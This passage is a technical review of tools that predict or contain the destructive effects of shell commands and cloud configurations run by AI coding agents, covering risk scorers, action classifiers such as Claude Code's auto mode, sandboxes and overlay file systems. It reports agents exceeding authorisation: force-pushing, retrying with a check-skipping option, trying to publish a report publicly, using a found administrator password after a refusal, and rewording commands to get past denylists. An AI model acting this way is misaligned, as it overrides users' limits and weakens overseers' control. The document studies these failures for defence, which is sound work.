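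In one of their examples, a Puppet configuration is meant to install the programming language Go and remove another language, Perl. On the version of Ubuntu they used, Go depended on Perl. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go brings Perl back, and the computer ends up with both. If Puppet installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go, leaving neither. Puppet reports no error in either case.

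Enforcing a fixed order doesn't help. Suppose both languages are already installed and Puppet must handle Perl first. Puppet detects that Go is present, removes Perl, and takes no further action, although removing Perl also removed Go. The next run reinstalls Go, which also reinstalls Perl, so a configuration that requires Go deletes it on every second run.

Rehearsal checks a configuration by translating each item in it into a small program that can create, delete and copy files and folders. These programs have no loops and involve a limited number of paths, so questions about them are decidable. A solver then looks for a starting disk state from which running the items in two permitted orders gives different results. If there is none, Rehearsal can check whether a second run would change anything, and whether a file always ends up with the contents the configuration specifies. The last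 check can reveal that one item overwrites another's file.

With *n* independent items there are *n*! possible orders, so Rehearsal skips orders that differ only in steps that don't affect each other. It also ignores files that only one item touches. On 13 public configurations, it found all six that Shambaugh and colleagues had identified as faulty, and each analysis took less than two seconds. Without these shortcuts, several analyses ran for more than ten minutes. Running the orders in separate containers had taken hours for fewer than ten items.

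Within its model of the disk, Rehearsal catches every order problem, and its rare false alarms come from simplified package contents. But it can't analyse the shell scripts that Puppet configurations can contain, and the researchers chose test configurations without any. It also misses files that a package's installation script creates.

### Rules that the cloud enforces

Cloud services enforce many rules that don't appear in a configuration file. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) presents Zodiac, a system that discovers such rules for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For example, Azure requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. Terraform accepts a file that breaks this rule, and the error appears only when Azure rejects the request.

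Zodiac collects Terraform projects from GitHub and looks for patterns that nearly all of them follow. It then tests each pattern by deploying two similar configurations on Azure, one that follows the pattern and one that breaks it. The pattern counts as a rule if the first deployment succeeds and the second fails. From about 6,000 projects covering 52 resource types, Zodiac derived some 9,800 candidate rules, discarded about 5,600 using statistical tests, and confirmed 510 of the rest.

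The researchers then generated about 500 configurations that broke confirmed rules. Terraform's built-in validation reported a problem in 11.7% of them, but it found a real violation of this kind in only about 4% of the total. Zodiac's rules also exposed errors in 85 of the collected projects and in four official examples for Azure.

These rules predict failed deployments, but repairing a failure can lead to destruction. For example, Azure doesn't allow two networks joined by a tunnel to have overlapping addresses, but the overlap may cause no problem until Terraform tries to create the tunnel. Azure also prevents most direct changes to a network's addresses, so the repair may require deleting both networks and everything that depends on them. In the worst case this affects 36 of the 52 resource types, compared with an average of about seven across all the rules. These figures are upper limits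 on what somebody might have to recreate, and Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how much data such repairs destroy.

Organisations also write their own rules, such as a requirement to encrypt all storage. These are usually ordinary Python or Java programs, which are hard to analyse. *ControlsDSL* presents a language for such rules at AWS that is restricted enough for a solver to generate test cases and check whether two versions of a rule are equivalent. One useful rule would require deletion protection on every production database. With that protection on, AWS would have refused to delete the DataTalks.Club database, whichever state file Terraform was using.

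## Scoring commands with rules and language models

When an analysis can't determine a command's effects, a scoring system can decide whether the command may run. It adds up signs of danger and uses the total to permit the command, block it or flag it for a closer look. The total isn't the probability that the command will do harm. CARE, a checker that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, is a well-documented example. It normalises the command's text, computes a score with fixed rules and consults a language model only if the score is in the middle of the range.

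### How CARE computes a score

CARE rates four features of a command from 0 to 1.

| Feature | What it rates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class | What the program does | 0 for `ls`, 0.15 for `mv`, 1 for formatting a disk |
| Path | Where the command acts | 0 for a file in the project, 0.7 for writing to the system folder `/etc` |
| Pattern | Resemblance to known dangerous commands | 0 if none of 139 rules matches |
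| Structure | How the command is put together | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 0.9 for `eval` |

Of the 139 pattern rules, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16 and gave them less weight. The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

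CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, denies those that score 0.35 or more, and attaches a warning to the rest. The next table shows how four commands are scored. Liu and colleagues published the ratings in the `rsync` row. For the `rm` command, they published ratings for a version disguised with `eval`, which scored 0.975. Without `eval`, the structure rating falls from 0.9 to 0 and the score falls to 0.885. The last two rows use CARE's published values, assuming that no pattern rule matches.

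| Command | Class | Path | Pattern | Structure | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /var/log/*` | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.885 | Deny |
| `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.345 | Warn |
| `./job` | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | Allow |
| `mv a x` | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | Allow |

The first command deletes the system's logs and scores far above the upper threshold. The second copies a folder to another computer and scores just below it. `mv a x` gets the same low score whether or not `x` exists, because CARE rates a path by its location and doesn't check what is there. The program `./job` isn't on CARE's list of about 250 programs, so it gets the default class rating of 0.35. That is too low to trigger a warning, so CARE runs the program even though it could delete anything.

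A weighted sum can dilute a single strong sign of danger. Even a class rating of 1 adds only 0.30 to the score, which is enough for a warning but not a denial. AgentTrust, a similar checker with 170 rules, avoids this by giving a command the highest severity of any rule it matches (*AgentTrust*, 2026). However, a single badly written rule can then cause a false alarm.

CARE compensates by immediately denying some commands that have warnings. It denies a command that strongly matches a rule from a public catalogue, writes to a protected path, touches a secret such as a password file, or is rated at least 0.7 in a high-risk class. A language model judges the rest. It receives the command, the score and the matching rules, with a prompt to answer only "safe" or "dangerous" and to choose "dangerous" when uncertain. The model classified the `rsync` command as safe, so CARE allowed it.

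### The test on 549 commands

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. They had tuned its weights and thresholds on 1,313 other commands from the same sources, and they made sure that commands derived from the same template never appeared in both sets. They compared CARE with 22 regular expressions, Granite Guardian (IBM's model for recognising unsafe text) and Qwen3-Coder, a language model with 30 billion parameters that judged every command from its text alone. CARE also used Qwen3-Coder for its doubtful cases.

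| Method | Dangerous commands detected | False alarms | Destructive commands detected, of 26 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0% | 13 | 0.01 ms |
| Language-model judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 22 | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 24 | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 23 | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 23 | 2.32 ms |

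CARE detected 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and raised three false alarms, while the judge detected 148 and raised 37. The dangerous commands included ones that steal passwords, gain privileges or install programs that keep running after an attack. Only 26 were mainly destructive, and CARE detected one more of these than the judge did. Most of the dangerous commands came from collections of simulated attacks, so the test includes few of the accidents that destroy data in ordinary work.

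The language model inside CARE had little influence on these results. CARE gave warnings for 117 commands, denied 94 of them by its own rules and sent the other 23 to the model. The model denied 20 and allowed three harmless `rsync` commands. This reduced the false alarms from six to three, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues removed features one at a time from the version without a language model to see what each contributes. Detection fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the class rating, to 52.73% without the path, to 60.91% without the patterns and to 73.18% without the structure. Some of each drop may occur simply because removing a feature lowers the total score, which lets commands near the threshold through. Still, the order suggests that what a program does and where it acts matter more than how the command is put together.

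Moving the lower threshold changes the results far more than small changes to the weights do. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 0.15 to 0.10 and blocked everything above it, the detection rate rose to 96.82% and the false alarm rate to 23.10%. Of the 53 dangerous commands that CARE had missed, 46 scored between 0.10 and 0.15, as did 70 harmless ones. Unknown programs score 0.105 and ordinary network programs 0.12 if nothing else about them looks dangerous, so they probably make up most of this group. CARE's low false alarm rate therefore seems to depend on letting such programs run, and no threshold can separate harmless programs from dangerous ones with the same score.

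### Results on unfamiliar commands

Liu and colleagues also used two collections that the first test did not draw on. One has 69 entries from GTFOBins, none of which uses a program from the entries used to develop CARE's rules. The other has 123 commands from Exploit-DB, an archive of attacks on known software flaws. They paired each collection with an equal number of harmless commands. The detection rates below are calculated from their reported F1 scores and false alarm rates.

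| Method | GTFOBins: detected | GTFOBins: false alarms | Exploit-DB: detected | Exploit-DB: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 35% | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Language-model judge | 88% | 23% | 72% | 22% |
| CARE | 59% | 13% | 54% | 8% |

On Exploit-DB, the regular expressions had the highest F1 score, 81.52%, compared with 73.95% for the judge and 66.33% for CARE. They found 86 of the 123 attacks and raised two false alarms, while the judge found 88 attacks and raised 27 false alarms. Liu and colleagues attribute the regular expressions' high score to the repetitive wording of published attacks, which often contain the same few deletion commands. The result is weak evidence of how well the expressions would work on commands that people word in their own way.

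CARE's false alarm rate rose from under 1% in the main test to between 8% and 13% in this one. This was partly because nearly a third of the pool from which Liu and colleagues drew the harmless commands contained words that look dangerous, such as `rm` in a command that clears temporary files. An organisation whose staff often run such commands can expect a rate closer to the higher range.

In another test, the 30-billion-parameter model wrote 600 attack commands, and Liu and colleagues used a sandbox to run the commands that each checker allowed. Without a checker, 449 commands (74.83%) ran successfully. The regular expressions lowered the success rate only to 72.67%. CARE lowered it to 37.33% without its language model, but only to 52.50% with it. The model allowed 92 commands that the rules would have blocked, and 91 more attacks succeeded as a result. Liu and colleagues suspect that the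 model was too lenient because the same model had written the commands.

This test counted a successful run as harm even if it destroyed no data, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing checkers. The results also show that a model added to reduce false alarms can cause many more misses when the commands change. Liu and colleagues recommend the version without a model where preventing harm matters more than avoiding interruptions.

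On 300 everyday tasks, the version with the model blocked one command, while the version without it blocked seven. The judge that examined every command blocked 44, and Granite Guardian blocked 131.

### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Two fifths of the commands in the main test were dangerous, but dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary use. If an agent issued 10,000 commands and ten were dangerous, CARE, at its measured rates, would detect about 8 of the ten (0.7591 × 10) and miss about 2. It would also raise about 91 false alarms (0.0091 × 9,990), so only about one alarm in 13 would concern a dangerous command.

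In general, if *r* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the checker detects and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The next table applies CARE's rates to three different shares.

| Dangerous commands in 10,000 | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 91 | 8% |
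| 100 | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 1,518 | 482 | 73 | 95% |

If ten commands were dangerous, the language-model judge would detect about seven of them and raise 1,124 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be for a dangerous command. Users who see that many false alarms have good reason to stop reading the alarms.

The number of false alarms is uncertain because CARE's rate comes from three errors in 329 harmless commands. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%, or about 30 to 265 false alarms. The regular expressions raised no false alarms in the same test, but a filter with a true rate of 0.9% would also raise none about one time in 20. CARE's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be right. Researchers would have to test a checker on about 4,000 harmless commands without a false alarm to show with reasonable confidence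 that it has a rate this low.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

People trained programs to classify commands before they used language models for this. In 2018, Hendler and colleagues tested several neural networks on malicious PowerShell commands, feeding in the text one character at a time. Such systems need many labelled examples and can learn that certain characters often appear in malicious text without learning what the commands do.

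In *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures*, Notaro, Haeri and colleagues (2024) used Huawei's cloud operations to develop a classifier that needs fewer labels. They started from BERT, a language model that is good at classifying text. They first trained it to fill in missing pieces of 71,164 shell scripts from GitHub, which required no labels. They then trained it on 47,158 commands that operators had run on Huawei's systems, each labelled safe, risky or blocked.

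About 80% of these commands were safe, 20% were risky and 0.3% were ones that nobody should ever run. The risky share is much higher than in the example with ten dangerous commands because "risky" covered any command that might irreversibly change a system and cause damage. The last row of the table uses a risky share of roughly 20%.

The classifier detected 91.6% of the risky and blocked commands, and 97.2% of its alarms were right. The best of the earlier methods reached 90.2% and 96.0%, so the overall gain was small. For blocked commands alone, detection rose from 75% to 87.5%, but the test contained only about a dozen such commands. An existing set of rules supplied the labels, which experts then corrected, so a good score partly means the classifier learned to reproduce those rules.

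Notaro and colleagues criticise earlier work for reporting only accuracy, the share of all commands that a classifier gets right. If ten commands in 10,000 are dangerous, a program that labels every command safe is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the dangerous ones. They also illustrate how a small change in the text can make a command dangerous. The command `echo 'kill 7890'` only prints text, but with backticks in place of the quotes, the shell runs `kill` and stops a program. A parser always distinguishes the two commands, while a learned classifier does so only if it learned the difference in training.

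Notaro and colleagues also used their classifier to check the company's existing rules. They sent cases where the two disagreed to experts, who found several risky commands that the rules had missed. The experts could then add rules for those commands without relying on the classifier to make the final decision.

### What a conversation can reveal

A modern language model can read the user's request along with the command, so it has a good chance of recognising that `rm -r photos-2019` fits a request to delete the photos but not a request to make smaller copies. Unlike CARE, it can also connect several steps, such as when an agent writes a script and later runs it.

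Claude Code's auto mode works this way. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and decides whether each action may go ahead. It doesn't examine actions that only read information or that edit files inside the project. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages:

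1. The model answers yes or no immediately, with an instruction to block in doubtful cases.
2. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the same action again and reasons step by step before it decides.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it released some actions that the first had rightly stopped. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the two-stage rates would give about 8 detections, 2 misses and 40 false alarms. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents only nine of the 52 actions.

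The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to label a dangerous action safe, and the output because it might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only the actions missed the fewest overeager ones, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

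Removing the output also removes information about the state. In the DataTalks.Club case, a classifier of this kind could have compared `terraform destroy` with Grigorev's request to delete only the duplicates, but it could not have read the state file to see that it included the production database.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and Claude might force-push, which replaces the history on the server and can discard other people's work. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to correct this error by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefit outweighed the other errors it caused.

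Vague requests make the problem worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that left an action's target, extent or risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of these actions were file edits within the project, which the classifier never examined. Among the 160 actions it examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the authorised ones. When the usual command for a cleanup task wasn't available, agents often achieved much the same effect by editing the files that record a system's state.

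Auto mode did much better when the danger was obvious. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%, while people who saw them in approval prompts blocked 13.6%. Anthropic had improved the classifier by then, so the commands don't account for all of the difference from Ji and colleagues' result. Still, a rate measured on one kind of action is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

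One improvement was to give the classifier more information about the repository, including whether it is public or private. Before `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives Git's list of uncommitted changes. After these and other changes, its miss rate on attacks written by the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Many of those attacks involved stealing data, so the improvement for destructive commands alone may have been larger or smaller.

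OpenAI uses a similar reviewer in Codex, but only for actions that need to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that out of a typical 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. A command such as `mv a x` inside the project therefore runs without review. The reviewer, based on GPT-5.4, approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions, which included irreversible operations.

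The reviewer also stopped 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions when destructive deletions and data tampering were excluded, and 90.2% when all categories were included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because the damage was not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The lower figure therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as destructive.

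Both companies' models are much stronger than the 30-billion-parameter judge in CARE's tests, so that judge's 67.27% isn't the best a language model can do. The newer figures aren't directly comparable with it, because the newer classifiers were tested on different actions and could read the user's request.

### Identical commands with different effects

A stronger model still can't recognise a danger that is absent from everything it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make` in two projects. The user's request and the agent's command are the same in both, but the command deletes only old build results in one project and also deletes the source code and Git history in the other.

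They turned this idea into a test with 102 dangerous tasks. In each one, a user asks an agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Every task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so a checker with no information about the tool's code has to treat both alike. The table gives the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm and the share of harmless twins in which the checker blocked the command. The last three rows all use the model GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge.

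| Checker | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Judge that reads the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same judge with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same judge with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE made almost no difference, as expected from its score for an unknown program. Auto mode did only slightly better, but Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of one of Anthropic's models, so the real product may perform differently. The judge that read the conversation prevented most of the harm, but mainly by blocking tools in general, including nearly two thirds of the harmless ones.

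The second-to-last row is the closest to static prediction by a language model. The model read the command and any files the command referred to, predicted the effects, and passed the prediction to the judge. Harm fell to 3.9%, the lowest rate in the table, but the judge blocked as many harmless twins as before. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the judge uncertain, which leads it to block the command.

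For the last row, they ran each command in a sandbox and gave the judge a short report of what had changed. This is no longer static analysis, but it shows what the judge had been missing. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, but the command also dropped three tables. The report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the judge blocked the command. The agent then made a backup, ran only the migration script and left the tables intact.

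The observed effects helped only a capable judge in this way. With a weaker model, the report reduced the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. This was apparently because the model blocked fewer commands without clear evidence and often failed to identify the damage in the report.

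## Using the predictions to limit what an AI agent may run

Before an agent runs a command, its harness (the program that executes the language model's commands) can permit the command, refuse it or refer it to a person. The harness can permit forms known to be harmless, such as `ls -l`, and block forms known to be destructive, such as a recursive deletion of the home folder. It also needs a default for everything else, including rewordings that nobody thought to list.

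Defaults differ between products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses and found that their built-in command filters ranged from no rules in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. For edits made with the harness's own file tools inside the project, three of the six asked the user by default and three made the edits without asking.

### A day of 1,000 commands

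Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands in a day, five of them destructive. The allowlist covers 698 harmless commands, and the denylist blocks two destructive ones. The other 300, three of them destructive, match no rule. The table compares ways of handling these 300. The 13.6% in the third row is the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. The last row uses the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in March 2026.

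| Treatment of the 300 unmatched commands | Questions for a person | Harmless commands refused | Destructive commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit them | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ask a person who catches every destructive command | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who catches 13.6% of them | 300 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Refuse them | 0 | 297 | 0 |
| Let a language model decide | 0 | About 1 | 0.5 |

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss. Let *q* be the cost of answering a question, *p* the share of questions that concern a destructive command, *d* the share of those that the person catches, and *L* the average loss when one runs. Asking costs less than permitting if

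*q* < *pdL*

In the example, *p* is 1%. If each answer takes ten seconds, the 300 questions take 50 minutes. If the person catches every destructive command, asking saves time overall when the average loss exceeds 17 minutes of work. If the person catches 13.6% of them, the average loss has to exceed about two hours. Asking is therefore a poor default in a disposable test folder and a better one on a production database.

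Refusing by default prevents the most damage in theory, but an agent can hardly do its job if 297 of its harmless commands are refused each day. Refusing by specific rules blocks far fewer of them. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) counted 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary research work, 26 of them from a rule against destructive verbs. The harness also blocked some harmless commands because it refused a whole line if one command in it broke a rule. In a typical case, the agent tried to enter a folder, copy files from another computer and list the result. The harness refused all three steps, although only the copying broke a rule.

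### Agents that look for another route

The table counts each command once, but an agent often tries something else after a refusal. If a rule blocks `ls`, an agent can still list the files with `echo *`, but one that knows only `ls` has to report that it can't. The same denylist can therefore stop a weak agent but not a capable one, even if both are only trying to finish the user's task.

A denylist reliably prevents an effect only if it blocks every command the agent knows that has that effect. A more capable model knows more of these commands, so replacing the model can make a denylist inadequate even if its rules stay the same. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists did not fully block what they were meant to block.

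Anthropic's records of its own agents show how an agent can try something risky without ill intent, because it treats a failure as an obstacle to its task. In one case, a check stopped a deployment and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, from a later Anthropic article, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

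*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents stop early when their permissions are restricted. It ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with strict ones enforced by the operating system. The restrictions removed administrator rights, made most folders read-only and limited network access to approved sites. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the restrictions, agents stopped early in 2.7% of runs, compared with 2.4% without restrictions. They mostly kept working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

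For two tasks, the researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one of the agents. They attributed 97% of the change in cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code after failing to install it. These workarounds were legitimate because the restrictions ruled out certain means, not the goal. The result is therefore good evidence that agents persist, but weaker evidence that they will bypass a prohibition. A few of the database trials come closer to showing that. Kaya and colleagues reported that some agents responded to a refusal by using an administrator password they had found in a table.

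Other agents stop when a request is refused. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate blocked certain web requests, and agents tried to cross it in only 5 of 90 steps. All five came from one combination of harness and model, and the gate stopped them all. In the scenario where the gate blocked the agent's path to its goal, the agent stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs. These agents saw a message that the gate had blocked their request, whereas those in Davidovich and colleagues' study saw only ordinary error messages. A clear refusal may make agents less likely to look for a workaround, though neither study tested this directly.

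Harnesses can also limit the number of attempts. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach rather than evade the block. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and consults the user. If a filter misses 2% of the wordings of a destructive command, an agent that tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A limit of 20 attempts lowers that chance to 33%, and a limit of three lowers it to 6%.

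### What people approve

The widely quoted figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts comes from Anthropic's account of Claude Code in March 2026. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if only three of 300 prompts concern a destructive command, a reviewer who rejects only those three still approves 99%.

The test behind the 13.6% is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% catch rate, the ten-second questions in the example would be worthwhile only if the average loss exceeded five and a half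 hours of work. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files.

Adding a person to an automatic check helped surprisingly little. The testers caught six of the commands that auto mode had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. People who see fewer prompts might read them more carefully, but this test can't show how much more carefully.

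Many approval prompts also give users little information for judging a command. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In another 80, users had let the agent act without prompts.

Users who tire of permission prompts tend to remove them. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule permitting some shell commands. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, so those commands still reach its classifier. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

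Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about the software's design rather than its safety, but they show that users read plans. A person can judge a deletion more easily from a short list of the affected folders or tables than from the command itself.

### Permissions, isolation and snapshots

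Some safeguards work without predicting how the agent will word a command. The simplest is to give the agent narrow permissions. If its account can't write to `/srv/live`, the operating system blocks deletions there whether the agent uses `rm`, Python or a compiled program.

Narrow permissions can make agents less successful and more expensive to run. Under the strictest rules that Davidovich and colleagues tested, success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and spending per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Part of the drop in success was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something that the rules prohibited. The rules changed several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of banning deletion.

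Permissions also don't prevent an agent from misusing the access its work requires. For example, an agent that must edit a report can overwrite it with nonsense. An agent can also exceed its own account's permissions if it finds a more powerful key, as happened in the PocketOS case.

Isolation goes further by running commands in a sandbox or container that can reach only selected files and services. It protects everything outside the sandbox, but not the files the agent can change inside it. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose extent Zhong and colleagues could determine, 42% caused harm beyond the project folder. Confining the agent to that folder would not have reduced the harm in the other 58%.

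Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, including test suites and builds. Codex and Cursor then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, so users face approval prompts again. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated prompts like these lead users to turn the sandbox off.

Snapshots make damage reversible rather than preventing it. Git does this partially, but it doesn't save files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore, and an agent can delete the folder that holds Git's history. Restoring a snapshot of the whole disk avoids these problems but may also discard the user's own recent work.

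Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that records an agent's changes separately and applies them to the real files only when the user agrees. By default, it takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can undo a mistake. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but YoloFS kept them separate from the real files until the user could review them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed fewer answers from the user.

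Agents undo damage less reliably than those 11 tasks suggest. Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks, and agents reversed something in 66. Of the other 36 tasks, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when a separate language model judged the observed effects before the system kept them. This comparison measures how well agents correct themselves, so it is weak evidence of how much a user's final review would catch.

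### Trying a command on an overlay

An overlay lets a command read the real disk but saves its changes in a separate folder. When the command edits a file, the overlay stores the new version in that folder. When it deletes a file, the overlay adds a marker there that hides the file from the command. The command behaves as if the changes were real, and the folder then contains a record of them.

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe a Linux tool that works this way. A user types `try` before a command, reads the list of changed files, and then applies all, some or none of the changes. One of their example scripts contains the Steam updater's mistake. When the bug is triggered, `try` lists `/home` and `/etc` as deleted and prompts the user to choose whether to apply the changes, while the real folders are still intact.

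An overlay records what happened when the command ran, so it needs no specification of `rm` and no rule for reading the script. It can also be more complete than a tool's own preview. In one comparison, `try` reported effects that the dry run of the copying program `rsync` left out. Applying the changes copies the recorded result to the disk without rerunning the command, so the user gets the result they reviewed.

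On five scripts written by ChatGPT, `try` took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long as running the scripts directly. The fixed time needed to prepare the overlay matters more for small commands. In tests on five programs with built-in dry runs, `try` took 0.26 seconds on average, and the dry runs took 0.03.

Long lists of changes can overwhelm users, so Lamprou and colleagues added an optional summary by a language model. The summary is easier to read, but a user who relies on it may miss an important file if the model leaves it out. They designed `try` to protect against accidents, not against programs that deliberately escape from it.

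*ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) uses overlays to show the effects of each line while a person is still writing a script. Whenever the user saves the script, ShellVis runs it on a virtual copy of the disk. Each command writes to an upper overlay. ShellVis lists the changes there, then moves them to a lower overlay before the next command runs.

The main ShellVis example involves the same mistake as the Gemini CLI incident. A user wants to sort photos into folders by year but forgets to create the folders, so photos from the same year would overwrite each other. ShellVis shows a file called `2022` where the user expected a folder. The user adds `mkdir` before the move, and the original photos are unharmed.

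Seven people with between one and 20 years of shell experience tried ShellVis, and all of them gave its sandboxing the highest rating for helpfulness. The tasks were simple and suited to the tool, so the ratings are evidence that people like the approach, but not that it prevents accidents. Several participants pointed out that users could miss a problem in a loop iteration that wasn't displayed. The prototype is also unsafe for general use because it runs on macOS, where an absolute path still leads to the real file.

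Even a perfect overlay shows the effects of only one run. If someone starts the faulty Steam script by its full path, `try` lists the deletions the developers intended, without exposing the bug. A command may also behave differently if it detects the sandbox.

### Effects on outside services

Discarding an overlay undoes changes to local files, but it can't recall an email or restore a database on somebody else's server. If an agent had run the PocketOS request in an overlay with network access, the hosting company would still have deleted the volume, and discarding the overlay would not have restored it.

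Cutting off the network prevents this, and `try` can do so on request. ShellVis doesn't control network requests. Wu and colleagues disable the network by default and report each attempted connection to the judge. A command that needs a reply from a server then fails, so its later effects remain unknown. Wu and colleagues suggest routing requests through a recorder that returns placeholder answers, but a script may behave differently when it gets one. Downloads from software registries are easier to permit, because the downloaded files stay in the sandbox and disappear when it is rolled back.

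Horowitz and Heer propose stopping the script at each request to an outside server and showing the request to the user, who could approve it, correct the script or type in the reply the server would probably send. They haven't tested this, and it leaves the decision to the user, who must judge each request before knowing its effect.

Outside services can provide protection that the agent's computer can't, such as keys limited to certain operations, deletion protection and a delay before deletion becomes final. None of these can take back information the agent has already sent. When Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on a broader set of 682 tasks, 21.2% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any safeguard. They attribute this to leaks of passwords and keys, which rollback can't undo.

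### Where static checks still help

Static checks are most valuable for requests to outside services, because a harness can examine the text of a request before sending it but can't test its effect first. A check will miss requests that it has no specification for, so the agent's key must still have limited permissions.

Static checks can also warn a developer before anyone runs the script. SaSh finds the Steam bug by examining the case in which `cd` fails, even if the script has always worked on the developer's computer. A trial run on an overlay would reveal the bug only if `cd` happened to fail during that run.

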